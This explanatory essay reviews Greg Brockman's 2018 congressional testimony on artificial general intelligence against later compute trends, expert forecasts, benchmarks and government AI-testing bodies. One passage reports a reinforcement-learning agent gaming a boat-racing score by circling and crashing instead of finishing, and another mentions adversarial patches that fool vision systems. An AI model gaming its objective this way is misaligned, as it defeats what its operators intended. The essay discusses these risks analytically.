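# Greg Brockman's 2018 House testimony on artificial general intelligence, checked against later events

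## The hearing and Brockman's argument

On 26 June 2018 Greg Brockman, co-founder and chief technology officer of the research organisation OpenAI, testified before two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do. The usual view in Washington was that AGI was decades away. Brockman argued that it might come sooner, that nobody could yet tell, and that governments should start preparing anyway.

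The Subcommittee on Research and Technology and the Subcommittee on Energy met jointly for a little under two hours. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Hearing Charter* (2018) states that the purpose was to understand the state of AI, how narrow AI differs from general AI, and what research was under way on general AI. Brockman testified alongside Tim Persons and Fei-Fei Li. Persons was chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates and advises for Congress. Li, a Stanford professor and chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, appeared as co-founder of AI4ALL, a nonprofit that brings high-school students from under-represented groups into AI research. A fourth witness, Jaime Carbonell of Carnegie Mellon University, could not attend because of a medical emergency, so the committee entered Carbonell's written statement in the record.

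OpenAI was then a nonprofit less than three years old. VentureBeat listed Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel among its backers that week. OpenAI released ChatGPT more than four years after the hearing.

Brockman gave the committee his views in a five-minute spoken statement followed by questions, a longer written statement, and later answers to members' written questions. He made his claims more strongly in some of these than in others.

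### From narrow AI to AGI

Narrow AI is a system built or trained for one task or a small set of tasks. Barbara Comstock, who chaired the hearing, gave the example of a machine that excels at poker but cannot parallel park a car (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, Brockman accepted the contrast between one task and many but thought it incomplete, because systems also differ in competence, meaning whether they can solve only easy tasks or hard ones too. He wrote that generality and competence are connected in practice because engineers who wanted to solve harder problems had ended up building more general learning systems, letting the machine learn more by itself and supplying less human knowledge.

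The technique behind this is the neural network, a program of many simple connected units that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Brockman traced the modern form to the 1980s, when computers could run only networks too small to solve interesting problems. In 2012 a team that included his co-founder Ilya Sutskever trained one large enough to sort images into categories far better than any other method. By his figures, accuracy on a standard test rose from 75% in 2011 to about 98% in 2017, compared with around 95% for people. Speech recognition and machine translation soon switched to neural networks too. At the hearing, Brockman credited Li's work on image recognition. Li had created ImageNet, a large image collection and benchmark that contributed to these advances.

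The same method could learn to recognise images or speech, depending on the data, but a network that had learned one could not then do the other. Carbonell gave the example of a person who can drive a car and will manage a small truck after a few awkward moments, whereas a self-driving car's software, if moved into the truck, would misjudge distances, braking and turning. In the statement that the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology printed with the record, Carbonell wrote that AI systems then in use had to learn a closely related task from scratch. Carbonell also listed "AI = deep neural nets" among common myths, since several other approaches had dominated the field and then lost favour. Brockman's evidence therefore showed a general technique producing narrow systems, but his case for AGI also required that the technique would produce general systems at larger scale.

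AGI lies further along the same spectrum. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Brockman gave starting companies, making business deals and writing books as examples of such work. Randy Weber, who chaired the Energy subcommittee, read the definition back and asked what "most economically valuable work" meant. The phrase could mean either the majority of economically valuable work or the work with the highest economic value. Brockman answered with more examples, including cleaning up disaster sites, and conceded that the field had not entirely agreed on a definition.

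Others at the hearing defined AGI differently. Comstock used the term for intelligent behaviour across a range of cognitive tasks, and Persons used it for a system at least as intelligent as a human. OpenAI's definition sets an economic test, which a machine could in principle pass without thinking like a person. Some of the later disagreement about dates stems from these differences in definition.

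### Data, compute and algorithms

Brockman starts from the claim that every AI system depends on data, compute (the computing work used to train or run it) and algorithms. If a shortage of any of these is holding AI back, the way to judge the timing of AGI is to look at how fast each shortage is easing.

Data had been scarce because networks learned from examples that people had labelled by hand. Brockman saw two ways round this. A network could learn from unlabelled text, as a recent OpenAI language model had done with 7,000 books. Or researchers could use compute to generate data. A simulated robot can practise for as long as there are computers to run the simulation, and OpenAI Five, the company's program for the video game Dota 2, learned by playing against itself. The second way works only where someone can build a good enough simulator, a limit he did not dwell on. A game is easier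 to simulate than a business negotiation. Where simulation does work, it turns a shortage of data into a demand for compute, so much of his argument depends on compute.

The compute figures came from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), a post published the month before. It covers the largest training runs. A training run is the process, lasting days to months, in which a model learns from data. The post measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for one day. Where a research paper gave enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, and assumed that they ran at about a third of capacity. AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, trained on two graphics chips for five to six days, which comes to 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by direct count and 0.0058 by the chip-based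 estimate. Carey (2018) explained in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the comparison was between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go from Alphabet's subsidiary DeepMind. Training AlphaGo Zero took about 300,000 times as much compute.

Brockman told the subcommittees that this amount had doubled every three and a half months since 2012. Moore's law, the historical trend in computer hardware, had a doubling time of 18 months and would have given a 12-fold rise. The numbers fit together:

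- 300,000 is about 2 to the power 18.2, so the rise took a little over 18 doublings.
- 18.2 doublings at 3.5 months each take about 64 months.
- In 64 months, a quantity that doubles every 18 months grows about 12-fold.

Sixty-four months is five years and four months, so Brockman rounded up when he said "six years". Six full years of Moore's law would have given a 16-fold rise. OpenAI aimed for its compute estimate for each system to be accurate only within a factor of two or three, but a threefold error at one end of the comparison would move the doubling time only to about 3.2 or 3.8 months. *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, by AI Impacts, quotes the original wording that Brockman relied on. OpenAI later revised its post to use a 3.4-month doubling time for AI compute and a two-year doubling time for Moore's law. This lowers the Moore's law figure from 12-fold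 to 7-fold and makes the contrast with AI compute larger.

He said that if phone batteries had improved as much, one that used to last a day would now last 800 years. He expected the growth to continue for at least another five years.

The comparison with Moore's law is somewhat too favorable to the trend. Moore's law describes improvements in hardware. The growth in training compute came partly from better chips, but OpenAI attributed it primarily to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were "willing to pay the economic cost of doing so". Brockman mentioned the faster computers and the use of many machines together, but not the willingness to pay. Spending can rise much faster than chips improve, but it can also stop rising, and OpenAI's post acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the trend.

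Brockman had no trend to offer for the remaining factor, algorithms. On the eve of the hearing, he told VentureBeat that everything OpenAI had built used simple ideas, and that nobody knew whether they were the right ones because nobody had yet pushed them until they failed. So he told the subcommittees that nobody knew whether the coming compute, together with near-term improvements in algorithms, would be enough for AGI, or whether the field would have to wait for a further breakthrough.

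Brockman gave no date or probability. In his spoken statement he concluded that "we can't confidently rule it out". In the written statement, which is more even-handed, he wrote that it seemed unwise "to be too confident in either direction", at least until more evidence came in. When a member pressed him on timing, he added that this did not mean AGI would happen soon. He was most guarded in the answers he sent afterwards, writing that OpenAI and everyone else probably still had many blind spots about how to build AGI safely, and that he expected many of the relevant insights to come from sciences other than machine learning.

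This is a fairly strong argument against confident claims that AGI is far off. It is weaker support for "sooner than commonly expected", the phrase he used in both statements. Ben Garfinkel explained why in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, a guest post for AI Impacts that mentions Brockman by name. He pointed out that if people had been underestimating how fast compute was growing, they had also been overestimating how much progress each unit of compute yields, because the progress they had seen had taken far more compute than they thought. They had probably also overestimated how long the growth could last. In other fields, people usually take fast-rising inputs as a bad sign. People in the pharmaceutical industry, for example, worry that research spending has grown exponentially while the flow of new drugs has held steady.

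Garfinkel argues that predicting early AGI from the compute trend requires an independent estimate of how much compute AGI needs, a reason to expect that amount before growth hits its limits, and a reason to think that having it would nearly suffice. Brockman supplied none of these. He came closest when he said that networks in 2018 usually had about as many artificial neurons as an insect has biological ones, but he warned in the same sentence that the numbers were not directly comparable. Brockman's "cannot rule it out" still holds for early AGI, but the objection mostly undermines his suggestion that the compute figures alone should lead anyone to expect AGI sooner.

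### Why others disagreed

Comstock had said in her opening remarks that AGI was decades away, which was the official consensus. A White House report of October 2016 had concluded that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades", as the language-industry news site Slator reported. Two months before the hearing, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) estimated that AGI was many decades away and reported that experts generally agreed.

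Persons went a little further, telling the subcommittees that general AI was unlikely "for decades if at all". This was stronger than the written testimony, in which GAO attributed the view to "some observers" and left out "if at all". GAO had also not studied the question closely. Its assessment was based on a forum of 21 experts in July 2017, nearly a year before the hearing, and Persons later wrote to Comstock that it "did not explicitly focus on narrow AI versus AGI".

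Daniel Lipinski, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee's Research and Technology subcommittee, noticed that the two witnesses differed and asked whether GAO had missed something. Brockman said he did not know the GAO report well enough to comment on it (OpenAI had taken part in the study) and returned to the compute figures. He complained that most discussion of AGI was based on emotion or intuition. In the transcript, Persons disputed none of the figures. He agreed that computing power, data and algorithms were all advancing together, but said many people in the field were "mildly skeptical" about the pace because the problems are extremely complex and human intelligence is hard to mimic when nobody has properly defined or understood it. He added that GAO's experts expected AI to make people better at their work, not to replace them. Lipinski then cut him off because time was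 short.

Brockman and Persons agreed on the inputs but disagreed about what they would produce, and neither had a measurement that could settle the question. Persons's point that intelligence is undefined is an objection to AGI as GAO understood it, a match for human intelligence across every setting in which people interact. It is a much weaker objection to OpenAI's economic test, since a system can outperform people at a job whether or not anyone has a theory of what intelligence is. But Persons was right that more computing power does not by itself make a complex problem tractable, and Brockman implicitly accepted this by expressing uncertainty about algorithms.

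One member, Bill Foster, sided more with Brockman. Foster had used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s, and he told the hearing that the algorithms had changed little since then while the difference in computing power was "breathtaking". He expected a huge leap forward even if nobody had a brilliant new idea.

When Comstock asked all the witnesses in writing about the best research path towards AGI, Li cautioned against making AGI the focus at all, an objection that had little to do with dates. In answers that the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology printed, Li wrote that the field had little consensus on whether distinguishing AI from AGI was necessary or even made sense, and that existing AI was already affecting people in finance, criminal justice and healthcare. Li instead wanted "human-centered AI", which would draw more on what is known of human intelligence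 and enhance people's skills instead of replacing them. Its makers would also attend to its effects, including bias and the loss of privacy.

Li also thought machines still understood little. An image-captioning program in Li's laboratory once described a picture as a man riding a horse and missed that both were statues. This is a fair warning against reading too much into benchmark scores. But Li's preference about where to direct research does not bear on whether AGI will arrive, and Brockman could have accepted most of Li's programme without changing his argument. He had himself written that fairness, transparency, privacy and bias needed serious attention, but he thought companies already had the most incentive to fix those problems and that AGI was the neglected one.

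Carbonell's position was between the others. Carbonell called AGI an "aspirational goal" that researchers would approach in small steps, such as getting systems to apply what they had learned from one task to the next, and compared impatient colleagues who hoped to reach it more directly to people seeking gold at the end of a rainbow. Carbonell did not call AGI impossible or give a date for it.

### The danger of rapid change

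Brockman raised these points with legislators because of the danger he saw in AGI. He told them its core risk is that it could cause rapid change, and he named three ways that could go wrong.

A machine might pursue a goal that its operator had specified badly. Brockman's written answers include a small example from OpenAI's own work. Researchers trained a system to get a high score in a boat-racing game, assuming that it would learn to finish the race. Instead, it learned to score points by circling endlessly in a lagoon and knocking over targets as they reappeared, while catching fire and crashing into other boats.

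Malicious people might also subvert systems already in use. Brockman described researchers who could print a patch that makes a computer vision system detect whatever object they choose. Such a patch on a stop sign, he said, could confuse a self-driving car. Asked about misuse, he said a hacker might take over a whole fleet of such cars.

His last case, which he described in the least detail, was an economy that grows out of control for its own sake instead of improving people's lives. The closest he came to an illustration was a line in his written statement about systems that do social harm by blindly pursuing a badly specified goal, which he likened to what happened to the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008. Described that way, the case resembles the boat race, but on the scale of a society and with no one in particular in control.

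In each of these cases, people would have too little time to notice and correct a mistake. Brockman wrote that people could end up somewhere they did not want to be before they realised where they were heading. At the hearing he compared thinking about AGI in 2018 to thinking about the internet in the late 1950s. The internet's builders had left out security, and others then spent some 30 years trying to fix this. AGI might go through a similar history much faster. The worry depends on the change being fast once AGI comes, not on AGI being near, so someone who agreed with Persons on the date could still share it.

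Brockman's argument is in some tension with his answer to Lipinski about jobs that morning, when he said that people always overestimate how rapidly new technologies can change things in the short term. He did not explain why AGI would be an exception, though his written statement suggests a reason: he expected growth to accelerate markedly once AGI existed, with "creative computers" doing much of the work alongside people. He had offered measurements for compute, but he offered none for this forecast about a technology nobody had built.

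He asked policymakers for two things: to measure the progress of AI, and to lay the foundations for international coordination.

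## The claim that AGI could come sooner than expected

Brockman hedged most of what he told the subcommittees about timing, but he forecast without hedging that the compute used in the largest training runs would keep growing at its recent rate for five more years. It grew quickly, but in 2023 the largest runs used about a thousandth of the compute they would have used at that rate.

### The compute forecast

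OpenAI and Brockman stated the forecast three times in six weeks, more strongly each time. In its May 2018 study, OpenAI wrote only that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue" in the short term, and warned that past trends could not show how long it would last. In his written statement, Brockman wrote "We expect this trend to continue". He also mentioned five years of "substantial increases in compute each year", but gave no rate. At the hearing, he said he expected the doubling every three and a half months to continue for five years, using only proven hardware.

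The transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology leaves little doubt that he meant the full rate. He said that the phone battery that had come to last 800 years would, five years later, last 100 million, and he told Lipinski to think in terms of about ten orders of magnitude. The arithmetic agrees:

- 60 months at 3.5 months per doubling is about 17 doublings, or 145,000-fold growth.
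- 800 years times 145,000 is 116 million years.
- The earlier 300,000-fold rise times 145,000 is about 4×10¹⁰, a little over ten orders of magnitude.

AlexNet used 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, or about 5×10¹⁷ operations. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as many, or about 1.5×10²³. Another 145,000-fold increase over five years gives roughly 2×10²⁸ by 2023. This reading is lenient because it starts the five years at AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017. Starting them at the hearing would add eight months of growth and make the figure about five times higher.

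OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates that training it took 2.1×10²⁵ operations, about a thousandth of the forecast. Epoch AI marks the estimate as low-precision, and OpenAI's 2018 counts could be off by a factor of two or three, but errors of that size cannot explain a thousandfold difference.

The largest training runs of 2026 also fall short of the compute Brockman expected by 2023. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, relays a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ operations for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong forum post, gives a rougher guess of 1.3×10²⁷, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5, and projects 2×10²⁸ only for a model in 2028. If that projection is right, Brockman's expectation will be met five years late.

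| Training run | Year | Operations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 5×10¹⁷ | OpenAI |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 1.5×10²³ | derived from OpenAI |
| First GPT | 2018 | 1.8×10¹⁹ | Parekh |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1×10²⁵ | Epoch AI |
| *Brockman's forecast* | *2023* | *2×10²⁸* | derived from House Committee |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5×10²⁶ | Epoch AI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | Parekh |

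Training compute still grew much faster than Moore's law. The record for a single training run rose about 140-fold from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4, doubling every nine months for just under five and a half years. Moore's law, with the 18-month doubling time Brockman used, would have produced a 12-fold increase.

Other ways of measuring the trend give faster growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, gives a doubling time of 5.2 months since 2020, or fivefold growth a year. That figure covers only frontier language models, which started well below the record set by a Go program, so some of their growth was catching up. For notable models of all kinds, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives 4.1-fold growth a year since 2010, a doubling time of just under six months. AlphaGo Zero used an unusually large amount of compute for its day, so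 a trend line that ends on it looks steeper than the trend for the field as a whole.

Growth slowed mainly because of cost. Up to 2018 researchers could afford to keep adding chips, because even the largest runs used hardware that cost, by OpenAI's estimate, only single-digit millions of dollars. Keeping up the pace for five more years would have required a further factor of roughly 14,000 from more chips or longer runs, on top of the tenfold gain expected from Moore's law. If that factor came entirely from chips, a $5 million cluster would become a $70 billion one, at a time when the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

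Companies still spent enough to keep compute growing much faster than chips improved. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers and the speed of each chip both grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, while their hardware costs roughly doubled each year. By March 2025 the largest supercomputer, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips and had cost about $7 billion. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer training runs.

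AI developers also did not always want the biggest training run they could afford. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* that OpenAI then gave GPT-5 a smaller final training run. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10²⁶ operations, less than a hundredth of Brockman's figure for 2023. A reply in the thread notes that Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions.

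Garfinkel objected that Brockman had no independent estimate of how much compute AGI would need. Brockman also greatly overestimated how much compute would be available, but the systems of 2026 do things that few people in 2018 expected so soon, using a small fraction of the amount he forecast. Algorithms, the one input for which he had no trend to show, must have improved a good deal. His mistaken forecast therefore hurts his argument less than one might expect.

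### OpenAI Five and the first GPT

Brockman's choice of examples also looks odd in hindsight. He featured OpenAI Five, which OpenAI had announced the day before. In his written statement, he said that it played Dota 2 at a semi-professional level, that it played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day, and that OpenAI aimed to face top professionals at the world championships in August.

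OpenAI Five lost there, once to a Brazilian professional team and once to a team of Chinese stars. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. That was a real achievement, but OpenAI Five could still only play Dota 2, and only with a small part of the game's characters. OpenAI later used the same training algorithm to teach language models to follow instructions.

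Those language models descend from a system that Brockman mentioned in one spoken sentence, as a network that "learned by reading 7,000 books". This was the first GPT, which OpenAI had released two weeks before the hearing. Radford, Narasimhan, Salimans and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained a network to predict the next word in some 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it a little more on labelled examples of each task, such as answering questions.

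GPT-2 followed in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, then came the model behind ChatGPT, then GPT-4, and eventually GPT-6 Astra. According to figures Parekh cites, training compute rose about fifty-million-fold from the first GPT to Astra.

The first GPT took about one eight-thousandth as much compute to train as AlphaGo Zero, so it would not have stood out on Brockman's compute chart. He cited it only as a way around the shortage of data, not as a step towards AGI, but it turned out to be better evidence for his case than AlphaGo Zero. Carbonell had objected that AI systems had to learn even a closely related task from scratch. By 2020, GPT-3 could attempt many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, without further training. The general technique did produce more general systems at larger scale, through text rather than games.

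### What people expected in 2018

Brockman gave no baseline for "sooner than commonly expected." The best available one is *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues, 2018), a survey published in a journal the month after the hearing. In 2016, it asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 352 respondents, taken together, gave a 50% chance by 2061 and a 10% chance by 2025.

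The survey's threshold is stricter than OpenAI's. A system that outperformed people at most economically valuable work but failed at some of it would meet Brockman's definition of AGI but not the survey's. The answers also depended heavily on wording. When the researchers were asked about machines fully automating every occupation, which sounds much the same, the 50% date moved from 2061 to 2138. So 2061 is a rough estimate, and the date for OpenAI's easier threshold would presumably have been earlier.

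Still, repeating the question shows how expert opinion changed. In 2022 the 50% date was 2060, almost the same as six years earlier. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the date in a larger survey of 2,778 researchers was 2047, thirteen years sooner. This shift towards Brockman's view came five years after he testified.

The 10% figure matters as much as the median because researchers who gave AGI a one-in-ten chance of arriving by 2025 considered early AGI possible. Brockman's cautious claim was therefore already close to the expert view. It was further from the view in Washington, where Comstock and Persons spoke of decades.

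### Measuring AI against OpenAI's definition

*GDPval*, which OpenAI published in September 2025, comes close to measuring whether AI can outperform people at valuable work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Other professionals compare a model's product, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet, with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

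The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, reports much weaker AI performance. It tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The projects took people about 29 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. Evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects.

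Both sets of results predate Astra, and the second is more than a year old, so the gap between them is now more informative than either score. Part of the gap comes from different standards of success. A model can win a *GDPval* comparison by doing slightly better than one expert's attempt, whereas a freelance project fails if a single file is corrupt or a scene is missing. The work differs too. *GDPval* tasks are well-specified office work with the background files attached, while a freelance project often involves video, 3D models or several pieces that must fit together, and errors can build up over many hours.

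OpenAI's definition also requires systems to be "highly autonomous". The freelance projects test that more directly, since nobody breaks the job into steps for the machine. Neither test covers physical work or jobs that consist mostly of dealing with people, which together make up a large part of any economy. Weber's question about what "most economically valuable work" meant is still open, and whether a given system qualifies could depend on the answer.

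Brockman also listed tasks he expected AI to do before AGI, and progress on them is uneven. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026 that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had tested over 36,000 mixtures for making proteins and cut the cost by 40%. In design and software, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) lists a printed circuit board, an animated car transmission and a 3D game among Astra's demonstrations. Surgery is further behind. In 2025 a Johns Hopkins robot carried out a key phase of gallbladder removal on eight organs from dead pigs without human help, but more slowly than a surgeon. Waymo's driverless taxis gave about 14 million rides in 2025, though Brockman imagined moving thousands of cars and drones around a city together, which is a harder problem.

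### Whether AGI has arrived

Brockman, now OpenAI's president, thinks AGI has more or less arrived. At Astra's launch on 3 September 2026, he told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026). He added that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in the one big moment he had once predicted. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him more bluntly as saying "I think we're there." In an interview recorded before the launch, he was less definite about which model it was, saying that the previous model, Astra or the next one might cross most people's threshold, according to *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”* (卜). By 15 September he had told the investment firm a16z that humanity had entered the AGI era,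 according to *OpenAI联合创始人布罗克曼：人类已迈入通用人工智能时代* (IT之家, 2026).

His case rested largely on computer use. Astra can operate ordinary software as a person does, so it no longer needs a purpose-built connection to each program. OpenAI also reports on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests reasoning in unfamiliar situations. Forlini notes that the second score depended on a special set of tools and that Astra got 66% with the standard set.

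One expert quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* argued that a high benchmark score proves strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system has crossed into a different category of intelligence. The better objection under OpenAI's economic definition is that using most office software is not the same as doing most jobs better than people, and Brockman offered no evidence of the latter.

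Brockman seems to have stopped treating the definition of AGI as a test. In 2018 he gave Congress an economic threshold that someone could in principle measure, but in 2026 he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, cites a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called it an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age, while also suggesting that it was "sort of" here or at least close.

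Forecasters outside OpenAI mostly still place AGI in the future. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). His co-founder Demis Hassabis, whose definition of AGI requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, expects it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). The researcher Ege Erdil was more doubtful in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

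Some of this spread comes from definitions, since full automation requires much more than Legg's minimal version of AGI. But even Erdil's date is two decades before the 2016 survey's date of 2061, and almost a century before its date for automating every occupation. If the doubters of 2026 are roughly right, AGI will still arrive sooner than most experts expected in 2018. But the newer dates are expert forecasts, as the 2016 dates were, and they could be wrong.

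The weaker claim, "we can't confidently rule it out", is harder to check against later events because it was about the evidence available in 2018. Even if AGI did not arrive by 2100, Brockman could still have been right that nobody in 2018 had grounds to exclude it. Refuting the claim required a strong reason for confidence, such as a proof that neural networks could not do some necessary part of the work, and nobody at the hearing had one. Later progress makes his caution look sensible, but it could not have shown the claim to be false.

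Brockman could have made his claim easier to prove wrong by attaching a probability, like the surveyed researchers who gave a 10% chance by 2025. Persons made a claim that was easier to prove wrong when he called general AI unlikely "for decades if at all". If "decades" means at least two, AGI before 2038 would count heavily against him, and both Legg and Hassabis expect it well before that.

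## The request that governments measure AI progress

Brockman's main request to Congress was for governments to put more resources into finding out where AI stood, how quickly progress was accelerating and what obstacles lay ahead. The United States and Britain have since set up teams that do part of this work. By late 2026, however, the American team had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress were proposing a regulator far stronger than anything Brockman had asked for.

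### What Brockman proposed

In his spoken statement, Brockman called measurement OpenAI's "primary recommendation". He said governments had to know which capabilities were likely to arrive when, so that they could plan with "forecasts rather than intuition". In his written statement, he presented measurement as a middle course between panic about AGI and the common reassurance that it was unfathomably far off. He did not return to the subject in his later written answers, though no member had asked him about it. The closest he came was suggesting that governments create datasets that represent their populations better than commercial datasets do.

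Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, asked whether AI required a new agency and whether Brockman had a model for measuring progress. Brockman said that he did, and that existing agencies were enough. According to the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, he was encouraged by talk of giving a mandate to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. He also proposed public competitions on problems that agencies wanted solved. His example was DIUx, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, which had released a set of satellite images and held a contest to analyse them. He also suggested standard environments in which universities and companies could test robots.

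This did not really answer McNerney. A competition shows what its entrants can do on one problem. It measures the speed of progress only if the organisers repeat it, and it is little help in predicting when a more general system will arrive. Brockman's best example of measurement at the hearing was OpenAI's own compute study, and he told Comstock that "we need more of that". Although the study measured past growth well, the forecast he drew from it turned out to be about a thousand times too high.

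Brockman had made the same request to the Senate in 2016, for nearly the opposite reason. In *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he argued that objective measures would help people tell real progress from hype, and reminded senators that advanced AI had "seemed just around the corner for decades". Two years later he was more worried about complacency. Measuring progress serves both purposes, since people who do not know how fast AI is moving can overestimate or underestimate its pace.

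The Senate statement also shows that contests can record technical progress without predicting when it will lead to a large business. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a race for self-driving cars over 150 miles of the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant managed seven miles. In 2007 six of eleven teams finished a DARPA urban course. Anyone who extrapolated from that rapid advance would have expected driverless taxis to become a large business long before they did.

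Jack Clark, then OpenAI's strategy and communications director, gave a House subcommittee a more detailed version of this request two months before Brockman testified. *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018) listed gaps in measurement at the time. Makers of self-driving cars kept their performance figures secret, researchers had no standard environments for testing robots, and there was little information on where governments and companies were using AI or whether it was ready for fields such as healthcare. Clark wanted Congress to make one agency the lead measurer of AI, and suggested NIST. Another idea was to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had written more than 700 reports on technology for Congress before it closed in 1995. Bill Foster, who had been trying to bring that office back, told the June hearing that speed mattered because the GAO's panel of experts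 had met a year earlier, and a year-old opinion on AI was already somewhat dated.

### What the two governments built

The House Science Committee, which had heard Brockman, introduced the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to a speaker at a later hearing quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Congress passed it as part of a defence bill that also required NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. In January 2023, NIST published the framework, which offers organisations guidance on finding, measuring and reducing the risks of their own systems. But NIST does not test anyone's models under it, so the government learns little from it about how fast the field is moving.

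President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closer to what Brockman wanted. It required companies to report to the Commerce Department on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected it and how it performed in safety tests. Training GPT-4, then the best-known model, had taken about a fifth of that many operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before many models had exceeded the threshold.

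The threshold would have become less useful over time anyway. Compute is easy to count, which makes it attractive as a legal trigger, but better algorithms let developers build more capable systems below any fixed threshold. Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra are above this one, but Anthropic says most of its 2026 models are not.

The Biden administration also created the AI Safety Institute within NIST in late 2023, in keeping with Brockman's advice to use existing agencies. The institute tested models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people hack computers or make biological weapons. It could not require companies to give it access, but OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let it examine major models before and after release. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that year, which was small compared with the cost of the models it was meant to examine.

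In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Commerce Department presented it as the industry's main point of contact in government. The centre kept testing models for hacking and biological or chemical weapons risks, still under voluntary agreements, and began assessing foreign models such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

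Britain's AI Security Institute is larger. The government started it in 2023 with £100 million, and it has more than 100 technical staff. It covers the same dangers as the American centre and also studies whether models can act without supervision, whether users can bypass the models' safeguards and whether people can keep control of the models. It too depends on companies for access. It dropped "safety" from its own name in February 2025, but it still publishes both individual results and trends across many models. It therefore comes closest to what Brockman described, although he was addressing the US Congress.

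### Testing in secret

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that asks AI companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The government can have access for up to 30 days. As written, the order provides the early access that measurement requires and disclaims any licence requirement.

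In practice, the government has applied more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. That same month, it placed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Anthropic then switched them off for all customers (DiMolfetta, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, 2026). The Commerce Department cleared their return at the start of July (Kelley and DiMolfetta, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). After seeing this, Anthropic's competitors may not feel free to refuse a preview. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare called the result a de facto licensing system.

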